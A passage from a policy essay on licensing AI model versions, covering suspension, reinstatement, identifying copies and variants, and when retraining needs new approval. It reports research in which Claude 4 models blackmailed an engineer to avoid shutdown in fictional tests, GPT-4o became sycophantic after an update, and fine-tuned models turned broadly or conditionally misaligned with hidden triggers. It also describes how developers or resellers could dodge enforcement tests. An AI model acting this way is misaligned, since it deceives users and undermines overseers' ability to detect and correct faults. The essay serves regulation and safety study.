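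The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 51 of 64 physical harm cases and 30 of 35 agentic cases. Eighteen of the 51 physical cases involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or medical advice, so the pharmacy's error would probably belong among them. Nobody had a reliable way to catch the dangerous answer as the chatbot gave it, but suspension is easier because it only has to prevent later answers.

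These numbers are less reliable than they look. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy, since Perez checked 24 mostly difficult cases in which both had agreed and changed five. He also coded deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, although no reliable screening for them exists, so a different convention would classify many cases as technical.

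The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Because the database collects incidents, it probably misses dangers that someone stopped quietly. The figures support the claim that authority is often missing, but they don't measure how many harms a permit would have prevented.

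### From information request to revocation

A version permit should allow measures short of full suspension, as California's new powers over driverless cars do. Longer or more severe measures should require stronger evidence.

| Step | When to use it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A credible report, or an unusual number of incidents | A complete answer |
| Ordered test | Signs that the version itself may be at fault | A result that either clears it or justifies the next step |
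| Restriction | A fault confined to one use, function or group of users | Proof that the developer has fixed that fault |
| Suspension | Serious danger that a restriction cannot contain | The conditions for reinstatement |
| Revocation | A fault the developer cannot or will not repair, or deliberate deception | A new application |

The European Commission is on the first step with OpenAI and Anthropic, having sent both companies information requests in October about their agents' attacks on other organizations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The uncertainty is partly about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers incidents that happened in tests. Being at this stage five months after the Hugging Face attack is slow for a model that might be on sale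 for less than a year.

A regulator therefore has to be able to skip steps. If a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, the regulator should suspend it before investigating further. A suspension based on suspicion should be temporary, as it is in Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. A basic test of an AI model may take days, so the suspension could lapse after two weeks unless the regulator published evidence that it could reproduce the fault.

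The right restriction also depends on the fault. For the ibuprofen error, blocking questions about medicines would be better than capping the number of users, as long as the regulator checked that the block worked.

### Getting the permit back

When the regulator suspends the permit, it should set three conditions for reinstatement: Tern has found the cause, the repair works on cases Tern has not seen, and the model performs well during a monitored return.

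To show that it has found the cause, Tern should be able to reproduce the dangerous answer on demand and predict which questions will produce it. Tern can't be expected to identify a faulty part, as Boeing could with the sensor that fed false readings to the 737 MAX's software. But it might find, for example, that Tern-2 makes the mistake only when a customer uses a brand name for warfarin. An independent investigator should repeat the work, using the weights, instructions and logs that the permit requires Tern to preserve. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents.

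The regulator, or a laboratory it appoints, should then test the repair with questions Tern has never seen. Otherwise Tern could train the model to answer the known examples and leave the underlying error in place. If Tern-2 answers 3,000 new questions about drug interactions without a dangerous mistake, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1 in 1,000. That holds only if the questions resemble what customers ask, including spelling mistakes and missing details. The test should also cover unrelated subjects and check whether the model now refuses harmless questions.

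No test will cover everything, so the model should return in stages, perhaps to a tenth of its users at first. Counting injuries would be too slow with so few users, as it is for little-used models. Pharmacists could instead read a random sample of real answers. If 1 in 500 answers about drug interactions was dangerous before the repair and the repair changed nothing, a sample of 1,500 would include about three dangerous answers on average and have a 5 percent chance of including none. Reading the sample might take a few days. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

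The regulator needs a deadline too, perhaps 30 days after Tern submits the evidence, by which it must either begin the staged return or explain which condition Tern has not met. Otherwise Tern could wait months for an answer, and the suspension would in effect become a revocation without the procedure for one.

Tern may decide that Tern-2 is not worth repairing and move its customers to Tern-3. It should still have to explain the cause, because Tern-3 may give the same answer.

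## Which copies and variants count as the same model?

A suspension of Tern-2 should cover every exact copy of its weights, and also its close descendants until someone shows that they lack the fault. No single definition of "the same model" achieves this, because Tern could escape an order limited to identical weights with a trivial edit, and an order covering every descendant would also stop versions that no longer have the fault.

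### Six versions of Tern-2

Suppose the regulator has traced the ibuprofen error to Tern-2's weights, and six versions are in use:

- the original model, which Tern sells with its own instructions and filters
- a compressed copy, in which Tern has stored each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper chips (engineers call this quantization)
- a copy with a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a business such as the furniture shop gives the model before each conversation
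- a copy behind a stricter classifier, which blocks questions about medicines
- a fine-tune, which the bank made by training Tern-2 further on its own customer letters
- a smaller model, Tern Mini, which Tern trained on Tern-2's answers (engineers call this distillation)

Compressed and fine-tuned versions of Tern-2 use modified copies of its weights. Tern Mini has separate weights and is related to Tern-2 only through having been trained on its answers.

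### Four definitions of sameness

An order that covers only identical weights applies to every exact copy of the model, regardless of who runs it or what instructions it is given. This works when the fault is in the weights, but a developer can escape the order by changing one weight in its last decimal place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone can also rearrange the weights without changing what the model does, by reordering the network's internal units.

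A regulator could instead define the model as the weights plus the surrounding system, which would make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separate models. This definition would work well if the pharmacy chain's instructions had caused the error. If the fault were in the weights, a revocation would miss nearly every copy, and rewording one sentence of the system prompt would evade it.

Under a behavioural definition, two models are the same if testers cannot tell them apart on agreed tests. Reordering the weights would no longer help Tern, but the result would depend heavily on which tests are used. A general comparison of answers can count two copies of the same weights as different models because one has a new system prompt. A test about ibuprofen and warfarin would count every model that makes the error as the same model, including a competitor's model unrelated to Tern-2. Tern could still avoid a match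 by training the model on the test questions.

Similar behaviour is also poor evidence that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues compared how several models predict the next word. Code Llama is a further-trained version of Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, a model trained independently. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

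Common descent covers any model made by altering Tern-2's weights, no matter how much its answers have changed. A developer could avoid this test only by hiding the connection or training a new model, perhaps on Tern-2's answers. The drawback is that descent has no natural cutoff, so the test also covers a repaired Tern-2 and might cover Tern-3.

The table assumes that the order names the original model as Tern sells it.

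| Variant | Identical weights | Identical weights and system | Same behaviour on general tests | Common descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed copy | No | No | Often | Yes |
| New system prompt | Yes | No | Depends on the prompt | Yes |
| Stricter classifier | Yes | No | Yes, unless the test asks about medicines | Yes |
| Bank's fine-tune | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
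| Tern Mini | No | No | Probably not | Only if training on answers counts |

The behavioural column is uncertain partly because "cannot be told apart" depends on how many questions the testers ask. Suppose the original gives a dangerous answer to 2.0 percent of medical questions and the compressed copy to 2.2 percent. If testers asked each model 1,000 questions, they would rarely notice a difference. If they asked each a million, they would almost always find one, and the compressed copy would count as a different model even though it is only slightly more dangerous. The rule should therefore specify how large a difference matters, rather than depend on whether testers can detect one.

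Descent should probably determine which models Tern must account for, and a test for the specific fault should determine which of them must stop. The compressed copy would almost certainly fail that test. The bank's fine-tune would stay suspended until the bank or Tern showed that it answered correctly, and the copy behind the stricter classifier could return once the regulator had confirmed that the block worked. Tern should also have to account for Tern Mini, because it may have learned the error from Tern-2. How far Tern could retrain any of these models before it needed a new permit is a separate question.

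### Why a product name is not enough

An order that identifies a model only by name can suspend the wrong one. Suppose the regulator suspends Tern's alias "tern-latest" on Monday, when it points to Tern-2, and Tern switches the alias to Tern-3 on Tuesday. The order now appears to suspend a model that nobody has examined, while customers who request Tern-2 by its dated identifier might be able to keep using it.

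Resellers may also supply a different model from the one the customer ordered. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a customer's software sends its requests) at three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven endpoints failed a check that identifies models from their answers, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

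Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks support a suspicion of substitution but do not prove which model answered or what the reseller intended. But if a patient complained about an answer from one of these services, a regulator might suspend Gemini for something another model had written. The regulator should therefore reproduce the error on the developer's own copy before acting against a version.

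Even reputable hosts may alter a model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differences were as large as if the company had switched to another model. Compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings could explain such a result. Only two of the companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

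### Hashes and hardware

The most precise identifier for a set of weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the permit records Tern-2's hash, a cloud company can search its storage for exact copies without knowing how the model works.

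A hash changes with every edit, so the original model's hash cannot identify a compressed copy or a fine-tune. Tern should therefore register a separate hash for each compressed copy it offers, and customers who fine-tune the model could register hashes for their versions. A hash also identifies only a stored file, so Tern could show an inspector the repaired weights and still use the old ones to answer customers.

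Hardware attestation can show whether a machine has loaded the permitted model. Some processors have a protected area (a trusted execution environment) that records which software and weights the machine has loaded and signs the record with a key built into the chip. A customer or regulator can then compare the signed record with the hash in the permit.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this protection slows a server, using one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the protected server produced about 3 percent less text per second and took 16 percent longer to begin an answer. With a single request, it lost 15 percent of its speed. These slowdowns look manageable, although a flagship model runs on many chips together and might be affected differently.

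Attestation works only if the company running the model cooperates. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need open-source serving software and a reliable way to get the correct hashes. Outsiders also have to trust the chip maker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protection against physical tampering as an open problem, especially when the attacker could be a government.

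Attestation is more useful for showing that a server runs the repaired Tern-2 than for showing that nobody runs the old version, because a signed record from one machine provides no information about undeclared machines.

### Comparing answers

When a regulator can't inspect the weights or the hardware, it can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and calculated a distance between the two sets:

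D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are two continuations from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, and E means the average. k counts the positions where two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. If the service runs the same model, its continuations match the trusted copy's as often as the trusted copy's match one another, so D is close to zero. The researchers worked out how large D could get by chance and flagged any larger value.

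At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of compression and a watermark. It detected the mildest compression, which reduces each weight from 32 bits to 16, much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. The bank's fine-tune would therefore probably count as a different model under a behavioural definition, even if it still gave the wrong answer about ibuprofen.

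Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same kind of test. On smaller models, it usually caught a compressed copy about 5 percent of the time, no better than chance. On larger models, it worked when the provider sent every request to the compressed copy, but detection fell to chance when only 20 percent went there. Other methods did no better. Programs trained to distinguish compressed models from the originals by their writing were right 49 to 52 percent of the time, and compressed and original models scored nearly the same on standard exams.

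That failure is fairly harmless when deciding which models an order covers, since a regulator would want the compressed copy to count as Tern-2 anyway. It matters more for enforcement. If Tern repaired the ibuprofen error with a small change to the weights, a general comparison might not show whether customers were getting the repaired model or the suspended one. The regulator would need to ask the model about medicines, and Tern could learn to recognize those questions.

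Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, which change even when the model is compressed. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the model, and most companies release few or none of these probabilities. Small differences in chips and software also affect them. In one trial, the researchers set two models to always choose the most likely token, which should make the answers repeatable. Across 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

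A newer test is much better at telling different models apart. It relies on models having favourites when asked to pick a random number, letter or colour. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five such questions to a service 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Each comparison gave a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were the same. The researchers combined the five p-values so that one very revealing question could outweigh four uninformative ones.

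The study tested this on 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in 240 combinations of an advertised model and a secret substitute. For the four models examined most closely, 250 requests were enough to give the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time, at a cost of less than five cents. However, every substitute was a different released model, so the study did not cover compressed copies or fine-tunes, which are the harder cases for a permit.

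An unchanged model can also fail the test. Miao and colleagues changed a model's system prompt or settings and compared its new answers with its earlier ones. After minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, such as a new persona. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the company for its system prompt and repeat the comparison, but it does not prove that the company switched models.

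The same answers can help estimate how often a company uses a substitute. Suppose Tern-3 picks the number 7 in 30 percent of its answers and Tern-2 in 60 percent. If a service that claims to run Tern-3 picks 7 in 39 percent of its answers, it may be sending about 30 percent of requests to Tern-2, the suspended model, because 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39. In simulations with an even mix of two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and under 2 with 2,500. The method assumes that the company mixes the models at random. If the company recognizes the test questions and always sends them to Tern-3, the estimate will be zero.

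### Tracing descent

A model's weights are better evidence of its ancestry than its answers are. Training starts from random numbers, so two independently trained models have their internal units in unrelated orders, even if they learned from the same data. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. To test whether two models were related, Zhu and colleagues paired each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other and checked whether the pairs fell in the same order.

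The researchers tested 21 public models with the same architecture as the smallest Llama and correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210, including one in which the descendant had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. Developers can reorder a model's units to hide its origin, so the researchers designed a second test that looks for two sets of weights that have to be reordered together. This test still worked after they retrained individual parts of a model from scratch. It could also tell which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used to start a 3-billion-weight one. The second test has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, although it behaved as it should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

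The regulator would need the weights of both models, which it could demand from permit holders. If it had only a model's answers, it would make more mistakes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test reports that one model descends from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected descendant does with a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 5 to 10 percent of the relationships it reported were wrong, and it missed 10 to 20 percent of the real ones.

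Those models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had tried to disguise them. An error rate like that is low enough for choosing which companies to investigate, but too high for suspending a business's model without further evidence. Further evidence is especially important because two independent medical models may give the same answers simply because they contain the same medical knowledge.

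A developer's own training records can provide stronger proof. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the fact that a model memorises examples from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. If Tern shuffled its examples at random, an unrelated model would favour the ones used last to train Tern-2 only by chance. The researchers checked more than 40 fine-tuned models against the training order of their parents. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. A permit could require developers to keep a record of the training order. The method normally needs the probability that the suspected copy assigns to each example, though testers can estimate this from its answers.

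None of this settles the status of Tern Mini. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a model that learned from another's answers as independent, because its weights began from different random numbers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such models by comparing a suspected student with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version has become much better at predicting one model's answers, that model was probably its teacher.

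In experiments with 19 students and four possible teachers, this method picked the right teacher almost every time. Only three of the four had actually taught any of the students. Without the earlier version, a simple measure of how well the student predicted each teacher's answers was wrong about every student for two of those three. Each student had learned from one teacher in its final stage of training, whereas a commercial model may learn from several. A competitor abroad could also refuse to hand over the earlier version.

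Tern could prepare for such cases by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that one watermark carried over to models trained on the marked text. The test flagged about 80 percent of those models' texts, and just over 1 percent of texts from comparable models trained on unmarked answers. Tern's records of the questions a suspected copier sent to the original model might also help. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) proposes an audit that starts from those questions.

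The regulator can avoid most of this investigation for Tern's own products. Tern knows how it made Tern Mini, so the regulator can require it to list in its permit application every model that started from Tern-2's weights or was trained on Tern-2's answers. The regulator would then use the tests to check the list, and would heavily penalize omissions.

### What an order can reach

Copies on Tern's servers are the easiest to stop. Tern can switch off the original, the compressed copy and any fine-tune that a customer made through its service. It can also cut off resellers, because they depend on its servers, even if it does not know who their customers are. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial services, 15 of which were run by people who did not clearly disclose their identity, so an order addressed to the resellers might never reach them.

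If a cloud partner such as Amazon or Microsoft holds its own copy of the weights, the effect of an order that binds only Tern depends on Tern's contract with that host. The regulator should therefore order the host directly and send it the hash, the product names and any aliases. Tern can supply a complete list of hosts if the model is closed, but any company with enough chips can offer an open model, as the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' study did with Llama.

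A suspension is much harder to enforce on downloaded copies. Nvidia has published the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the 16 models in Miao and colleagues' study. The researchers hosted Nemotron themselves, but for most of the other models they had to use the developer's official service, which the developer could have switched off. If a US regulator suspended Nemotron, Nvidia and American cloud companies would have to stop offering it, and American businesses would have to stop using it. But the researchers work at universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and neither Nvidia nor the regulator could delete their copy.

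In April 2024 Microsoft published WizardLM 2 and soon deleted it, because the model had not gone through the company's toxicity testing. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had already downloaded the model and shared it again. Microsoft had released it under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence, and could not withdraw the rights that licence gave them.

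Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that a developer could later change or revoke if a serious problem appeared. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to switch (30 days in the paper's example). Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. The proposal would give honest users a clear duty to stop, but Gagnon and colleagues accept that the notice probably would not reach every copy.

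A country's legislature could make running Nemotron unlawful there even if Nvidia's licence had promised users permanent rights. Websites that host models have the weights, so they could then block files with a matching hash and use descent tests to look for altered copies. The regulator could fine businesses it caught ignoring the ban.

Some proposals would build control into the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only while they held a valid licence. In principle this could work against someone who ignored every other order, but it would not help with chips already in use that lack the feature. It is also a crude way to stop one model, because the same chip may be running many others.

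The danger from copies that remain after a suspension depends on the model's fault. If an open version of Tern-2 gave bad advice about ibuprofen, a suspension could still prevent most of the harm, because pharmacies are easy to find and have no reason to keep using a model that injures their customers. But if the model helped people build biological weapons, the few who kept their copies would be the people the regulator most needed to stop.

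## When does retraining call for a new authorization?

A developer should have to apply again when retraining gives a model a new purpose or a major new ability, or when the retrained version falls outside limits the regulator agreed to in advance. Other retraining should require a test but no new application. The amount of training is a poor guide, because a few thousand examples can change a model's answers on subjects those examples don't cover.

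Updates are hard to handle when a permit covers one exact version. If Tern needed approval for every update, customers would keep getting the wrong answer about ibuprofen while the fix awaited approval. Without any approval requirement, the permit would soon cover a model nobody had assessed. And if every new version started with a clean record, Tern could erase a past violation by retraining.

Updates are frequent enough for this question to matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving new training. The model was still called GPT-4o after each one.

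### Four rules for products that change

The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device get some future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. Only certain types of change are suitable for a plan (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), and other changes can still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

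In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives an example of what such a plan might not cover. It describes a hypothetical intensive care alarm whose maker has agreed to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The maker could release a version that did this without another review, but it would need the FDA to review the alarm again if it wanted to advertise that the alarm could also predict emergencies.

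This works well for a device with one job, because the maker can count missed emergencies and false alarms before and after each change. But Tern-2 answers questions about almost anything, so no plan could list every answer that an update might affect.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." This is a change after release that the provider, the company legally responsible for the system, did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the act's safety requirements or alter its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not count, which makes the EU rule similar to the FDA's.

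A system's purpose can change without any training. If the furniture shop began using its assistant to screen job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though Tern-2's weights had not changed.

General-purpose models have no single purpose to alter, so the European Commission uses a different rule for them. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

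If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, Freshfields explains, it uses a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The European Commission deliberately set this threshold high. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below it, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

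The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Tern could therefore retrain Tern-2 every week without producing a new model in the Commission's sense. This helps enforcement, because if the Commission ordered Tern to withdraw Tern-2, Tern would struggle to argue that a retrained copy was a different model. But the same reading would also seem to keep a repaired copy off the market until the Commission agreed to its return.

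Cars have the most developed system for tracking software. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires a car maker to have an approved process for managing software updates, and the European Union has added the regulation to its type-approval requirements. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the maker must assess before each update whether it affects the vehicle's existing approval or requires an extension. This applies to updates installed in a workshop and over the air.

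The maker also gives the approved software an identification number, the RXSWIN. In the steering example in UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156*, the number begins with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and the rest identifies a specific version of the steering software. The maker must be able to show at any time which software versions a number covers. It must change the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so a smaller fix can keep the old number. An inspector who reads the number from a car can check whether its steering software matches the approval.

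These rules measure different things, and they would treat a retrained Tern-2 differently.

| Rule | What it measures | If Tern retrains Tern-2 to fix the ibuprofen error |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Performance at an approved purpose | No new application if the plan covers this retraining and the new version passes the plan's tests |
| EU "substantial modification" | Purpose, and compliance with requirements meant to limit risk | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects either one |
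| Commission's guidelines | Mainly the amount of training | Same model, however much Tern trains it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Effect on the features that the approval covers | Extended or new approval only if the repair affects those features |

California's list for driverless cars mostly covers where and when the cars drive. A version permit could borrow the FDA's advance agreement and the UN's identification number. The Commission's criterion is the easiest to apply because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it works only if a small amount of training changes the model only slightly.

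### A few thousand examples

The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the new version wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But in response to questions unrelated to programming, it also recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans.

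Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A "misaligned" answer is one that conflicts with what the developer intended. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and the original never did. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1.

The amount of training was tiny by the Commission's standard. Suppose Tern-2 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning uses about one five-millionth of the original amount. The customer would have to repeat it more than 1.6 million times to reach a third of that amount.

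A lower threshold would not solve the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained models in much the same way on secure code, and those models did not become misaligned. When they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class, the broad misalignment again did not appear in their tests. The amount of training was similar each time, so the difference came from the content.

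Later work suggests the effect is less common than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code with different random starting conditions. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. They point out that Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6 percent.

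The two groups disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-weight model through its training and concluded that stopping early would not reliably help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of more and larger models during training, and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. With GPT-4o, making each training step much smaller removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. The second study covers more models, so it is the better guide for training on code.

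The results were worse when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the study's general test, and stopping training early could not prevent this without losing much of what the models had learned. This is partly because the general test includes questions about human safety, which reckless advice affects directly.

None of these experiments resembles Tern's update, which would train the model on correct answers about ibuprofen. But they do show that an update can't be exempted from tests just because it is small. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how its answers to particular questions will change. If that holds up, a regulator might eventually know which answers to check before an update is finished, but for now it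 has to test the updated model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, changed the model in a way that the company did not expect. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

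The update went through a full set of checks before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results from the evaluations and the user trial. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

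By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in real use. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

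An exemption for minor updates would probably have covered OpenAI's sycophantic update, and a required test would have caught the problem only if somebody had thought to test for sycophancy. So the regulator would need reports from users as well as tests, and the developer would need a safe version to return to. OpenAI could reverse the update in a day because it still had the old weights and needed nobody's permission to use them. A permit should therefore keep the previous version authorized for a few months after each update, unless the regulator has suspended that version.

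### Does retraining fix the fault?

Retraining often improves a model's score on the test that exposed a fault. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines how far such improvements extend beyond that test. The company's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three such tests.

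The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such answers brought it to about 1 percent.

Training on scenarios similar to those three tests did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. A regulator that looked only at the tests might still have called the model repaired. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much about the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than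 the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations they wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. With about 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the three tests as it did with the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 85 million tokens, and it did better on the broader audit. So retraining can improve a model's behavior beyond what the tests cover, but the test score alone does not show whether it has.

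The ibuprofen error is a narrower fault than a willingness to blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. If Tern-2 has learned a wrong fact about warfarin, training it on correct examples may be enough. But if it tends to reassure customers whatever they ask, it would still give bad advice about other medicines after that training.

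Retraining meant to repair a model can also hide a fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for the same answers as computer code, which resembled the insecure training examples, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent.

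That is rare, but a popular model answers millions of questions. A fault this rare is also hard to find. A tester who asked 100 questions in the right format would miss it about two times in three, and one who asked 1,000 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. With the ordinary format, a tester would usually find nothing even after 1,000 questions.

Mixing good examples with bad ones hid much larger effects. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. To test a repaired Tern-2 properly, the regulator would need to know what Tern had trained it on, including any bad data that Tern had found and tried to counteract.

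More encouragingly, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to repair ten kinds of fault in other models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, Claude found a repair that improved scores on the relevant tests without reducing the model's general abilities, as far as a limited set of measurements could show. The best repairs also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

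These results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues. Claude had to improve scores on several tests for each fault at once, and the researchers then checked its methods on other tests, so a trick that fitted only one test was unlikely to succeed. But public tests already existed for all ten faults, and the repairs closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer that retrains its model every few months would need to know.

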